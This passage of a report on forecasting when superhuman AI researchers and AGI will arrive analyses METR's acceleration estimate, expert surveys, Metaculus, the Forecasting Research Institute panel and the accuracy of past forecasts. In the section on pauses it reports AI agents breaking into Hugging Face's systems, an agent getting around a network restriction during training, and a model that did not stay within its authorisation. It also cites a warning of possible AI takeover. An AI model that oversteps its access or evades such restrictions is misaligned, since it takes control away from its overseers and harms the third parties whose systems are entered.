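The last method deserves some caution. Discarding every run that doesn't match a new observation is a standard way to update a model, but under Kokotajlo's settings fewer than 4% of runs had reached such a speed-up, so the surviving ones come from an extreme corner of the parameter space. They give a good forecast if only the model's parameters were off. If its structure was wrong, they match the observed speed-up for the wrong reasons. When the team also required a 1.2x speed-up in May 2026, the predictions became later, because the remaining runs were accelerating less sharply. The team looked into why the model had missed but reached no strong conclusion. It had published quickly because of the urgency, and warned that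 there might be errors.

The size of the revision depends heavily on METR's central estimate. If the true acceleration was 1.3x and AI caused 80% of it, AI's contribution would be 1.24x. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. So the low end of METR's range would have surprised few people, while the central estimate moved Lifland's median by about three years.

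A consistent forecaster should not make revisions like this often. If she gives an event a 10% chance today, she should expect her later probabilities to average 10%, so the chance that she will ever give it 50% or more is at most one in five. In August Lifland gave the automated coder, an earlier milestone, a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027. If he thought the superhuman researcher was about as likely to arrive by the end of that year, he should have put the chance of a revision as large as November's at no more than 20%. One such revision isn't evidence of bad forecasting, though several in a row would be. The same team had already moved its dates in both directions.

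Other observers changed their forecasts less, or expressed them in different terms. thezvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people now treated superintelligence that year as the baseline. He thought plans should work whether or not the crucial events come in 2027. He also summarises the views of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who gave three days of talks after the METR report. Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a potential takeover by AI systems within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. A takeover is a different event from any of the five milestones, so his range can't go in the same table as the milestone forecasts.

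### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

Naam's data from OpenAI and Google point the other way. In September OpenAI published its AI systems' success rates on its researchers' actual tasks, by task length, for each month from January to July. Google DeepMind followed with a similar chart for a single period, and in November OpenAI extended its series and revised its method. From these data Naam derives 80% horizons of minutes at both companies, which he estimates are more than a hundred times shorter than the months of work that the *AI 2027* scenario had projected for this date.

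His figure for OpenAI is higher than the company's own because he allowed for researchers' ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the AI's tools. That makes it harder to accuse him of picking the most pessimistic number.

Both findings can be true. METR measured the pace of improvement on well-specified tasks and judged that Anthropic's speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people, with few contributions from AI working alone. A researcher who hands over fifty ten-minute jobs a day may get much more done, even if no system could do her week's work alone. Short horizons on real work are therefore weak evidence against a doubled pace. They are stronger evidence against extrapolating from that pace to an AI that replaces researchers by the end of 2027, because researchers' jobs include long, poorly specified work, which AI does badly in the OpenAI data.

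Naam's growth rates are also uncertain. People may give an AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hold down the measured success rate at a given task length. His analysis also includes little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published anything comparable. The strongest evidence of acceleration therefore comes from Anthropic and the best public data on real tasks from other companies, and outsiders cannot run either test on companies that haven't published the data for it. For this reason, Naam calls for a "race to the top" on transparency.

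Some claims from the other two companies are closer to METR's picture. *2027*, a personal blog by therandomarchivist, quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin saying in October that the company was starting to get onto a self-improvement "treadmill". Two weeks later, Alphabet chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that AI was already speeding up Google's training and releases. The same blog reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement in November. Executives have reasons to make such claims on an earnings call, and none of these statements includes a number.

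### Pauses and calls to slow down

In 2026, the arrival date began to depend on how fast companies chose to develop AI, as well as how fast they could.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement-learning training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In late September OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models more broadly after an agent in a training run got around a network restriction. Days later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorisation in internal tests.

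These steps probably moved arrival dates by weeks. GPT-6.2 Astra was out by November. Shelving a release also delays public access more than the company's own progress, and the superhuman researcher would first appear inside a company. A two-week halt is negligible compared with the three years between the dates in the first table.

A coordinated slowdown could matter far more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one in an essay on 12 September, while METR's staff were still working inside the company. He urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. By early December, according to thezvi's *AI #197*, Amodei had published a second essay setting out five elements for AI legislation,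 and OpenAI had agreed to some form of embedded evaluators.

OpenAI also proposed a measure for pacing, the perplexity of its base models. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower values mean better prediction of text. It is a single number and hard to dispute. But base models have not gone through post-training, which produced many of the recent gains, so an industry that paced itself by perplexity could keep improving its models quickly without breaking any limit.

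Companies also have to agree on when to slow down. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological-anchors model and now works at METR, thought that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's safety policy appeared to have been crossed too. If the company and its reviewers read the same private data and disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed, outsiders will find it very hard to predict when crossing one will lead to a pause.

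### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The November forecasts, like the August ones, leave out any substantial deliberate slowdown. This is a sensible way to isolate the technical question. It means, though, that "a superhuman AI researcher in 2027" is a conditional claim, and headlines usually drop the condition. To recover the plain probability, one needs two more numbers:

$$P(\text{by 2027}) = (1-s)\,p_0 + s\,p_1$$

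Here $s$ is the chance of a substantial slowdown, $p_0$ is the chance of arrival without one and $p_1$ the chance with one. If, for illustration, $p_0$ is 60% and $p_1$ is 5%, then a 10% chance of a slowdown gives an overall probability of about 55%, and a 50% chance gives about 33%. Two forecasters who agree about AI itself can therefore publish very different dates because they disagree about whether politics will slow it down.

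The forecast can also influence $s$. Lifland and colleagues immediately followed their new dates with a call for an industry-wide pause and an international agreement. If governments believe the forecast and act on it, it will have helped prevent the superhuman researcher from arriving in 2027.

Prediction is still possible in principle. Suppose everyone knew that the chance of a slowdown equals whatever probability the forecaster publishes. With the same illustrative numbers, a published figure $f$ is correct if $f = 0.6(1-f) + 0.05f$, which gives 39%. This figure already accounts for people's reaction to it, so publishing it would not make it wrong, as publishing 55% would. But nobody knows how governments and companies respond to published timelines, and there is no record of comparable cases from which to estimate this.

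Forecasting an early date may itself speed up AI development, because it can persuade investors to spend more and rivals to hurry. Anthropic was planning to sell its shares to the public in the same month that METR reported the company's pace had doubled, and NDTV said the offering could be the biggest ever. McCandlish worried about a similar effect, that details of the speed-up would help other developers go faster.

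This also makes the forecasts harder to score. If 2027 passes without a superhuman researcher, that will count against the November forecasts, unless companies have slowed down substantially. In that case, the forecasters can fairly say that their prediction never applied. Whether a slowdown was substantial enough will be a matter of judgement unless they write down beforehand what would count.

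## Surveys and forecasting platforms

Surveys and forecasting platforms collect dates from thousands of people, most of whom have no model, whereas the November forecasts came from a handful of people who work together and share one. The survey and platform answers are scattered, partly because respondents are dating different milestones and partly because they disagree about when the same milestone will arrive. Clear definitions would remove only the first cause. If the answers clustered, a planner could treat the cluster as a rough probability, even if respondents disagreed about how AI would reach the milestones.

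### How the wording changes the date

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that has surveyed published machine-learning researchers since 2016. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the third round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In autumn 2023 they invited researchers who had published in the past year at five leading conferences or in one journal, and 2,778 replied, about 15% of those invited. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the journal version in October 2025.

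Respondents estimated when machines would reach human-level performance under one of two descriptions. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and full automation of labour means that they can do the same for every occupation. Both descriptions exclude work for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as jury service, and concern feasibility rather than adoption. The median estimate was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour.

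A job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, let alone 69 years later. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and do not know what causes it, though they suggest several candidates:

- Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Before dating full automation, people had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last. Thinking about particular jobs may have made the whole seem harder.
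- Some may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
- Some may have dated adoption in spite of the instruction.

The gap also appeared in the 2016 round. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 researchers put HLMI 45 years away and full automation 122 years away.

The answer format also affects forecasts. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to one of two formats. Half received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated the number of years until each. The other half received three future dates and estimated the probability for each. Because assignment was random, the two groups should have held similar views, but for HLMI, the first group's combined answers reached 50% after 17 years and the second group's after 34.

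The raw answers show the same effect. Adamczewski (2024) tabulated the median response to each question in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

| Milestone | Median answer when asked for years | Median answer when asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| Full automation of labour | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

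One random half of the respondents put the chance of HLMI by 2043 at 50%, and the other half put it at 30%. Neither question format is known to be more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight, a reasonable compromise with no deeper justification.

Combining thousands of answers into one curve requires further choices. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points, then took the mean probability for each year. Adamczewski used curves that pass exactly through the three points, merged the HLMI and full-automation answers, and took the median probability for each year. His 50% date is 2073. The same people's answers can therefore yield a date of 2047, 2073 or 2116, depending on the question and method. Adamczewski was fairly confident that merging the two questions was an improvement, but had very low confidence that the median was better than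 the mean. He also found evidence that people quote the earlier HLMI date far more often than the full-automation date.

A fourth round came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 and of full automation by 2098, which narrows the gap between the two dates to 56 years. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. It collected the answers in December 2024, 21 months before publication and before the release of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, so the 2042 date does not reflect the field's reaction to the events of 2026.

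The HLMI date has moved earlier over the series. It barely changed between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months that included the launch of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier in the next round. The expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18. Each round used the same wording for HLMI, so a change of definition can't explain the shift.

### Questions with written criteria

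Forecasting platforms try to avoid vague milestones by stating in advance how a question will be settled. On Metaculus, where anyone can publish a forecast and be scored once the outcome is known, two questions about general AI have attracted the most attention.

The "weakly general AI" question requires a single system that can pass a text-based Turing test, correctly answer 90% of trick questions about what a pronoun refers to, match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of an American college-entrance exam, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from under 100 hours of play. For the "first general AI system" question, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to identify the machine, score highly on academic and programming tests, and control a robot that assembles a detailed model car by following the instructions.

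On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's median forecast for the arrival of AGI was August 2028 for the weak version, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the general version, from about 1,900. The four-year gap comes almost entirely from the questions' different criteria, since the two groups of forecasters overlap. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus's median for AGI was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026. The July median for the general version was close to the early 2026 figure, so most of the shift happened before 2026.

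Verifiable criteria like these are only proxies for what people care about. A company might automate nearly all its office work while the question stays open because no robot has built the car. Or one system might meet all four conditions of the weak question and still be unable to do a job for a week. Sarma and colleagues think that the need for verifiable criteria narrows the target and so probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those of surveys with broader definitions. If so, the gap between Metaculus's 2032 and the surveys' 2042 doesn't measure how much the two groups disagree.

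### Has it already happened?

By loose enough definitions, AGI has already arrived. A February 2026 comment in *Nature* argued that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, hinted that it might mark the start of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article.

A small poll taken a month later found wide disagreement among researchers. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the publication Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), published on the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports that the poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it was not trained for, at least as well as a well-trained person. Under this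 definition, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and only 3.9% thought it impossible. The median respondent therefore expected AGI between 2029 and 2031, more than a decade before the median date for HLMI.

The difference is less of a contradiction than it looks, because matching a well-trained person across a wide range of tasks is much easier than beating all workers at every task for less money. But no definition resolves another puzzle in the poll, where 52.4% said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough and 66% said that it exists or will come within five years. Those shares add up to 118.4%, so at least 18% of respondents hold both views. Compute trends and time horizons give them little help in forecasting the date of a discovery nobody has made.

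Other definitions turn AGI into a score. Sarma and colleagues describe one by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and others, which divides human cognition into ten domains and adapts psychological tests for each. On this measure, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. People then argue about which score matters rather than whether AGI has arrived, but they can at least observe the same number.

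Policymakers also struggle to define AGI. At a meeting of about 80 officials and specialists in the US Capitol in September 2025, speakers described it as scalable cognitive labour, as a "deception machine" that would leave governments in a permanent fog of war, and as a system that automates automation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), which records the meeting, also notes that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman has called AGI "not a super useful term", although OpenAI's stated mission is to make AGI benefit everyone.

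How people define AGI affects what they decide. RAND ran six sessions of an exercise in which participants advised a fictional US president after an American company claimed to have reached AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought the first country to reach it would gain a lasting advantage wanted to bypass normal government procedures.

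Forecasts are also sometimes cited with the wrong definition. In discussing the 69-year gap, Sarma and colleagues quote HLMI as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That definition comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, and it sets a far lower bar than "every task better and more cheaply". *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used an intermediate definition in a 2019 survey, requiring machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. All three definitions are abbreviated as HLMI, so a planner who reads only "HLMI by 2047" cannot tell which one the date refers to.

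### One definition, many dates

Measuring the remaining disagreement requires asking a group of people the same detailed question. The Forecasting Research Institute does this regularly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel includes AI scientists, industry figures, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments). Its questions mostly avoid the term AGI. One of them, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), is when self-driving cars will account for 20% of American ride-hailing trips.

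In April and May 2026 the institute did ask about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, judged by 2025 standards. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

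The 2050 is conditional on that agreement. Multiplying by 80% gives unconditional chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the plain 50% date is around 2057. (The multiplication is approximate, because the median of many people's products is not exactly the product of their medians.)

That date is later than the AI Impacts result of 2042, even though the panel's milestone is easier in some ways. The institute's AGI need not do any physical work, may fail at a tenth of the tasks and may cost five times as much as a person, while HLMI must do everything more cheaply than people. Other terms of the panel's milestone are stricter, since the system is compared with the best tenth of professionals and must be a product on sale. Most panelists must also agree that AGI exists, which could take years after it is built. It still seems likely that the two groups simply hold different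 views about AI.

Settling the question by a panel vote is a clever way around the third test, because the people who must apply the definition also decide whether it has been met. But each panelist then has to predict her colleagues' opinions as well as the technology, and the two are easy to confuse. In an earlier round, panelists estimated what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios as the best match for 2030. These shares are not probabilities, since an expert who thinks 23% of her colleagues will choose a scenario may give it almost no chance of winning the vote. The institute's report at first presented them as probabilities and changed its wording after readers objected.

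The institute's own analysis separates two sources of spread. Each forecaster is unsure, and forecasters also differ from one another. In symbols, if forecaster $i$ has a central estimate $\mu_i$ and an uncertainty (standard deviation) $\sigma_i$, the variance of the whole group's forecast is

$$\overline{\sigma_i^2} + \operatorname{Var}(\mu_i)$$

where the first term is the average uncertainty inside people's heads and the second is the disagreement between them. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that across all their questions each term accounted for roughly half the total. An expert who wanted her interval to allow for the possibility that her colleagues are right would therefore have to widen it by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$, or 41%, and very few people do that unprompted.

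Experts differ widely on individual questions. On whether AI will solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, the median expert gave 60%, but a quarter gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less. The AI Impacts data are even more scattered. By Adamczewski's estimate, the middle half of respondents put the chance of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048 between 1% and 60%. Researchers don't seem to realise how far apart they are. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

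The disagreement also extends to quantities with published measurements. The panel estimated when an AI system would have an 80% time horizon of eight hours on METR's software tasks. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028, and the median member of the public 2037. The best measured value was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. At METR's slowest doubling time, 196 days, the horizon would reach eight hours in August 2027. So the median expert either expected the trend to slow sharply or did not use it.

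### Why argument does not settle it

People may disagree in this way because they know different things, in which case they should converge as they share what they know. Sharing facts may not help if they reason from different starting points. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people with the same prior probabilities can't "agree to disagree" once each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows it, and so on. When well-informed people still disagree after long discussion, this suggests that their priors differ or that one of them doesn't trust the other's reasoning.

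In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 forecasters spent four months on questions about threats to humanity, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. Superforecasters and subject experts worked in teams, read one another's arguments and were rewarded for persuading people. Sarma and colleagues report that the two groups still disagreed substantially about AI risk at the end.

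The tournament was about risk, but it included one question on when AGI would arrive. Participants estimated when Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm that AGI exists, which is an unusual way to define its arrival.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |

Between 12 and 15 experts and around 30 superforecasters answered, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the pattern is still informative. The groups were fairly close over the long term, and the gap was widest for 2050, the date that matters most to someone planning now. By 2026 the order had reversed on the institute's panel, where superforecasters gave a slightly earlier median than experts. The new question uses a different definition and the experts are different people, so the reversal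 may not reflect a change in views.

In a later exercise, in 2023, the institute brought AI-risk sceptics and worried experts together for eight weeks, and they too still disagreed widely at the end. In a more recent pilot study, AI forecasting experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress will speed up so much that six years of advances, like those from 2018 to 2024, take only two. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Both groups were forecasting the same event, so definitions can't explain the difference.

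When the superforecasters assumed that AI beats human researchers at month-long projects, their estimate rose to 18%. Much of their scepticism therefore seems to be about whether AI will get that far soon, and less of it about what would follow. Whether AI wins at such projects can be observed, and the superforecasters have in effect said in advance how they would revise their estimate if it does.

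### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

The AI Impacts team finds people to survey through published papers, and the leading AI companies now publish less at the venues it uses. Portfolio reports that the team thinks staff at those companies are probably under-represented. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. All camps accepted that AI might come to improve itself, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that this would lead to explosive growth. A survey that reaches mostly academics will therefore tend to produce later dates than one that reaches the whole field.

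Earlier surveys probably leaned the other way. Of the 170 people who answered Müller and Bostrom's questions in 2012 and 2013, 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, and only 29 came from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), the conference group was also the most willing to reply. People who have chosen to work on general intelligence presumably think it is achievable. The mix of respondents also matters in the AI Impacts sample. Those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, so a change in the regional mix could shift the combined date even if nobody changed their opinion.

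Researchers may also be poor judges of how easily machines could replace them. When Grace and colleagues asked which existing occupation would be among the last that machines could take over, the most common group of answers, with 91 mentions, was computer and mathematical work. This is the respondents' own line of work, and the area in which Epoch AI found the clearest acceleration.

Company leaders have better information than any of these groups because they see unreleased models, but they also have stronger reasons to distort what they say. Wladawsky-Berger quotes *The Economist*'s remark that the grandest claims may come "with at least one eye on marketing". Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of what those leaders predict. Outsiders can't tell how much of that gap comes from better information and how much from salesmanship, and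 the leaders themselves may not know.

Prediction markets are supposed to fix the incentives by making people pay for mistakes, but they don't work well over long periods. Suppose a contract pays $1 in 2050 if AGI has not arrived by then, and money elsewhere earns 4% a year. A trader in 2026 who is 90% sure of winning should pay no more than 35 cents, because the dollar is 24 years away. Anyone who reads that price as a probability will infer a 65% chance of AGI by 2050, when the trader puts it at 10%. Platforms can correct this by paying interest on deposits, but Sarma and colleagues also point out that few people trade on distant questions, so a rich participant with a stake in AI companies could cheaply move the price to support a story about timelines.

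Superforecasters have the least distorted incentives and a proven record, but that record covers questions that resolved within months or a few years. It is unknown whether their skill carries over to an unprecedented event decades away. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours reviewed five groups of forecasters in *Shrinking AGI timelines* and found that each had brought its dates forward in recent years, each had its own weakness, and none seemed especially reliable.

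### What an average is worth

The usual defence of surveys is that individual mistakes cancel. This is true of independent mistakes. If each forecast has an error of typical size $\sigma$, and any two forecasters' errors have correlation $\rho$, the squared error of the average of $n$ forecasts is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If forecasters' errors are uncorrelated ($\rho = 0$), averaging the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question cuts the error by a factor of 41. With an illustrative correlation of 0.2, the 1,714 forecasts are worth about as much as five independent ones, and inviting ten times as many people would add almost nothing. AI researchers read the same papers and watch the same product launches, and their forecast dates moved earlier together in 2023, so their errors can hardly be independent. Grace and colleagues warn against a related mistake, which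 is to read the narrower confidence interval on their 2023 estimate as a sign that opinions had converged since 2022. The interval is narrower because more people answered.

An average can also describe a view that hardly anyone holds. When Adamczewski plotted respondents' probabilities for full automation by 2080 and by 2100, he found one large cluster near zero and another near 100%. The mean lies between them, and it works as a probability only if each group's share of respondents matches the probability that the group is right. Suppose 40% of researchers are sure of full automation by 2100 and the other 60% are sure it won't happen by then. The mean is 40%. If the believers are twice as likely to reply to the survey, the published mean is 57%, even though there is no new evidence about AI.

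Different ways of averaging the same forecasts can give different results. Adamczewski gives the example of one forecaster at 10% and another at 1%. Their ordinary mean is 5.5%, but taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives more influence to extreme views, yields 3.2%. If the second forecaster's estimate is 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean barely changes, to 5.05%, while the geometric method's result falls to 1.0%. The better method depends on whether the second forecaster knows something the first doesn't or is overconfident, and the survey answers contain no information about that.

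The choice matters less for the early part of the distribution, at least in calendar years. The table gives the dates by which four of these aggregates reach a 20% and a 50% chance of AGI. The panel's figures allow for the one-in-five chance that its members won't agree this century that AGI has arrived.

| Milestone and method | Answers from | 20% date | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of probabilities | 2023 | 2031 | 2047 |
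| AGI as the expert panel defines it | 2026 | 2039 | about 2057 |
| HLMI and full automation merged, median | 2023 | 2048 | 2073 |
| Full automation of labour, mean of probabilities | 2023 | 2051 | 2116 |

The 50% dates span 69 years and the 20% dates span 20. Relative to how far away the dates are, the two columns are about equally spread, so the respondents are no better informed about the near future than about the far future. But in every row, the chance of such a milestone by about 2050 is at least 20%, or very nearly, regardless of definition and method. All four rows use answers that people gave before METR reported on Anthropic in November 2026.

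## The record of past forecasts

None of those dates has arrived, so nobody can check them yet. But people have been predicting human-level AI since 1950, and in the past few years forecasters have also answered dozens of narrower questions about the next year or two. Their answers are the field's closest equivalent to the fire records of Knight's insurer. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and checking that takes a few dozen outcomes, preferably unrelated ones.

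### Ninety-five early predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined a database of 257 predictions about AI spanning six decades, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range and the 50% date if there was one. The researchers classed 62 of the 95 predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert. Of the expert predictions, 34% placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years after they were made, compared with 39% of the non-expert ones. The distributions of predicted time to AI looked almost identical for the two groups, and both resembled the distribution for the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed.

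The comparison between experts and non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column in their spreadsheet, and they agreed. The column recorded how each predictor had arrived at a date, and "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. So an expert who argued from a model counted as a non-expert, and a layman who deferred to experts counted as an expert. Ray Kurzweil and at least four other people appeared in both groups.

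Armstrong then sorted the predictors by occupation and found that 54% of predictions from AGI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% from other AI researchers, 47% from futurists and 13% from everyone else. Half of the predictions in that last group were more than 75 years ahead. He called the data "incredibly sparse", but the groups seem to differ.

Even a flawless version of the study could not have identified a good forecaster, because human-level AI had not arrived by 2012. The only predictions anyone could check were the 15 whose dates had passed, and all of them were wrong. Armstrong and Sotala also gave a reason for doubting the experts that does not depend on the spreadsheet. People develop good judgement when they soon find out whether they were right, but someone who predicts AI in twenty years has to wait twenty years to find out.

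### Questions that have resolved

Short-range questions do provide that feedback. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made their forecasts between June and October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of the outcomes were AI test results. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened.

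| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Multiplying the four probabilities in each column makes the results about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. This would be strong evidence for the experts if the four questions were unrelated, but all four depended on language models improving faster than people expected in 2022. If we treat them as one surprise, the ratio is closer to 3.

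On climate, both groups were too optimistic, so neither is simply pessimistic about technology. Superforecasters expected direct air capture to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but it removed 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that extended the current trend. Neither did the median of everyone's answers, though it was much more accurate than a typical individual's. The institute points out that many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit such rules.

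A second set of forecasts came from 421 people, mostly fairly junior AI professionals, who answered an online survey about what would happen by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's post *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports how accurate they were. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so one would expect them to overestimate progress.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
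|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
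| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts were nearly exact on two tests, too high on one and too low on two. The FrontierMath forecast is a little less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 raised the best score to 24% while the survey was still open. Revenue was almost twice the forecast amount, and public concern was less than a third of the forecast level.

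The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel did worse over a similar period. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares the panel's forecasts, including Todd's own, with what has happened since.

- On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average for experts, superforecasters or the public. The best system reached 53% by the end of 2025.
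- Most panelists expected an 80% time horizon of three hours at the end of 2026, a length that METR had already measured in April.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion of annualised revenue between them by the end of 2026. They had $100 billion by July.

Todd forecast that the horizon would be six hours, with a range of about five to nine, and considers that on track. His forecast may also prove too low. If the 80% horizon doubles every 4.2 months from April, the rate the UK AI Security Institute estimated, it will be about 12 hours by the end of the year.

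In Todd's overall ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were mostly the only group to overestimate it, and he suggests that what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen. The ranking covers eighteen months in which progress sped up. Someone who always forecasts fast progress will look skilful in such a period, just as a permanent optimist about shares looks skilful in a rising market. The ranking also rests on few outcomes. Of Todd's own formal forecasts, three landed inside his intervals and two were much too slow. If those were 80% intervals, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would do that badly or worse about a quarter of the time. It would take roughly 30 unrelated forecasts to reliably distinguish a perfectly calibrated forecaster from one whose 80% intervals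 contain the truth only 60% of the time.

One can sometimes show that intervals are too narrow before the outcome is known. For *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini (2025) asked readers of his website for 90% intervals on questions about AI. When they forecast how well an off-the-shelf system would rank in a programming contest, they could have entered 0 to 100, but their intervals were so narrow and so scattered that no result could fall inside more than half of them.

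Past forecasts have not all erred in the same direction. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 specific milestones in the 2016 survey of AI researchers six years later and concluded that the experts' timing had been "just right". An analyst at Open Philanthropy found that Metaculus forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks. Other analyses showed that Metaculus's AI forecasts beat chance but were less accurate than its forecasts in general.

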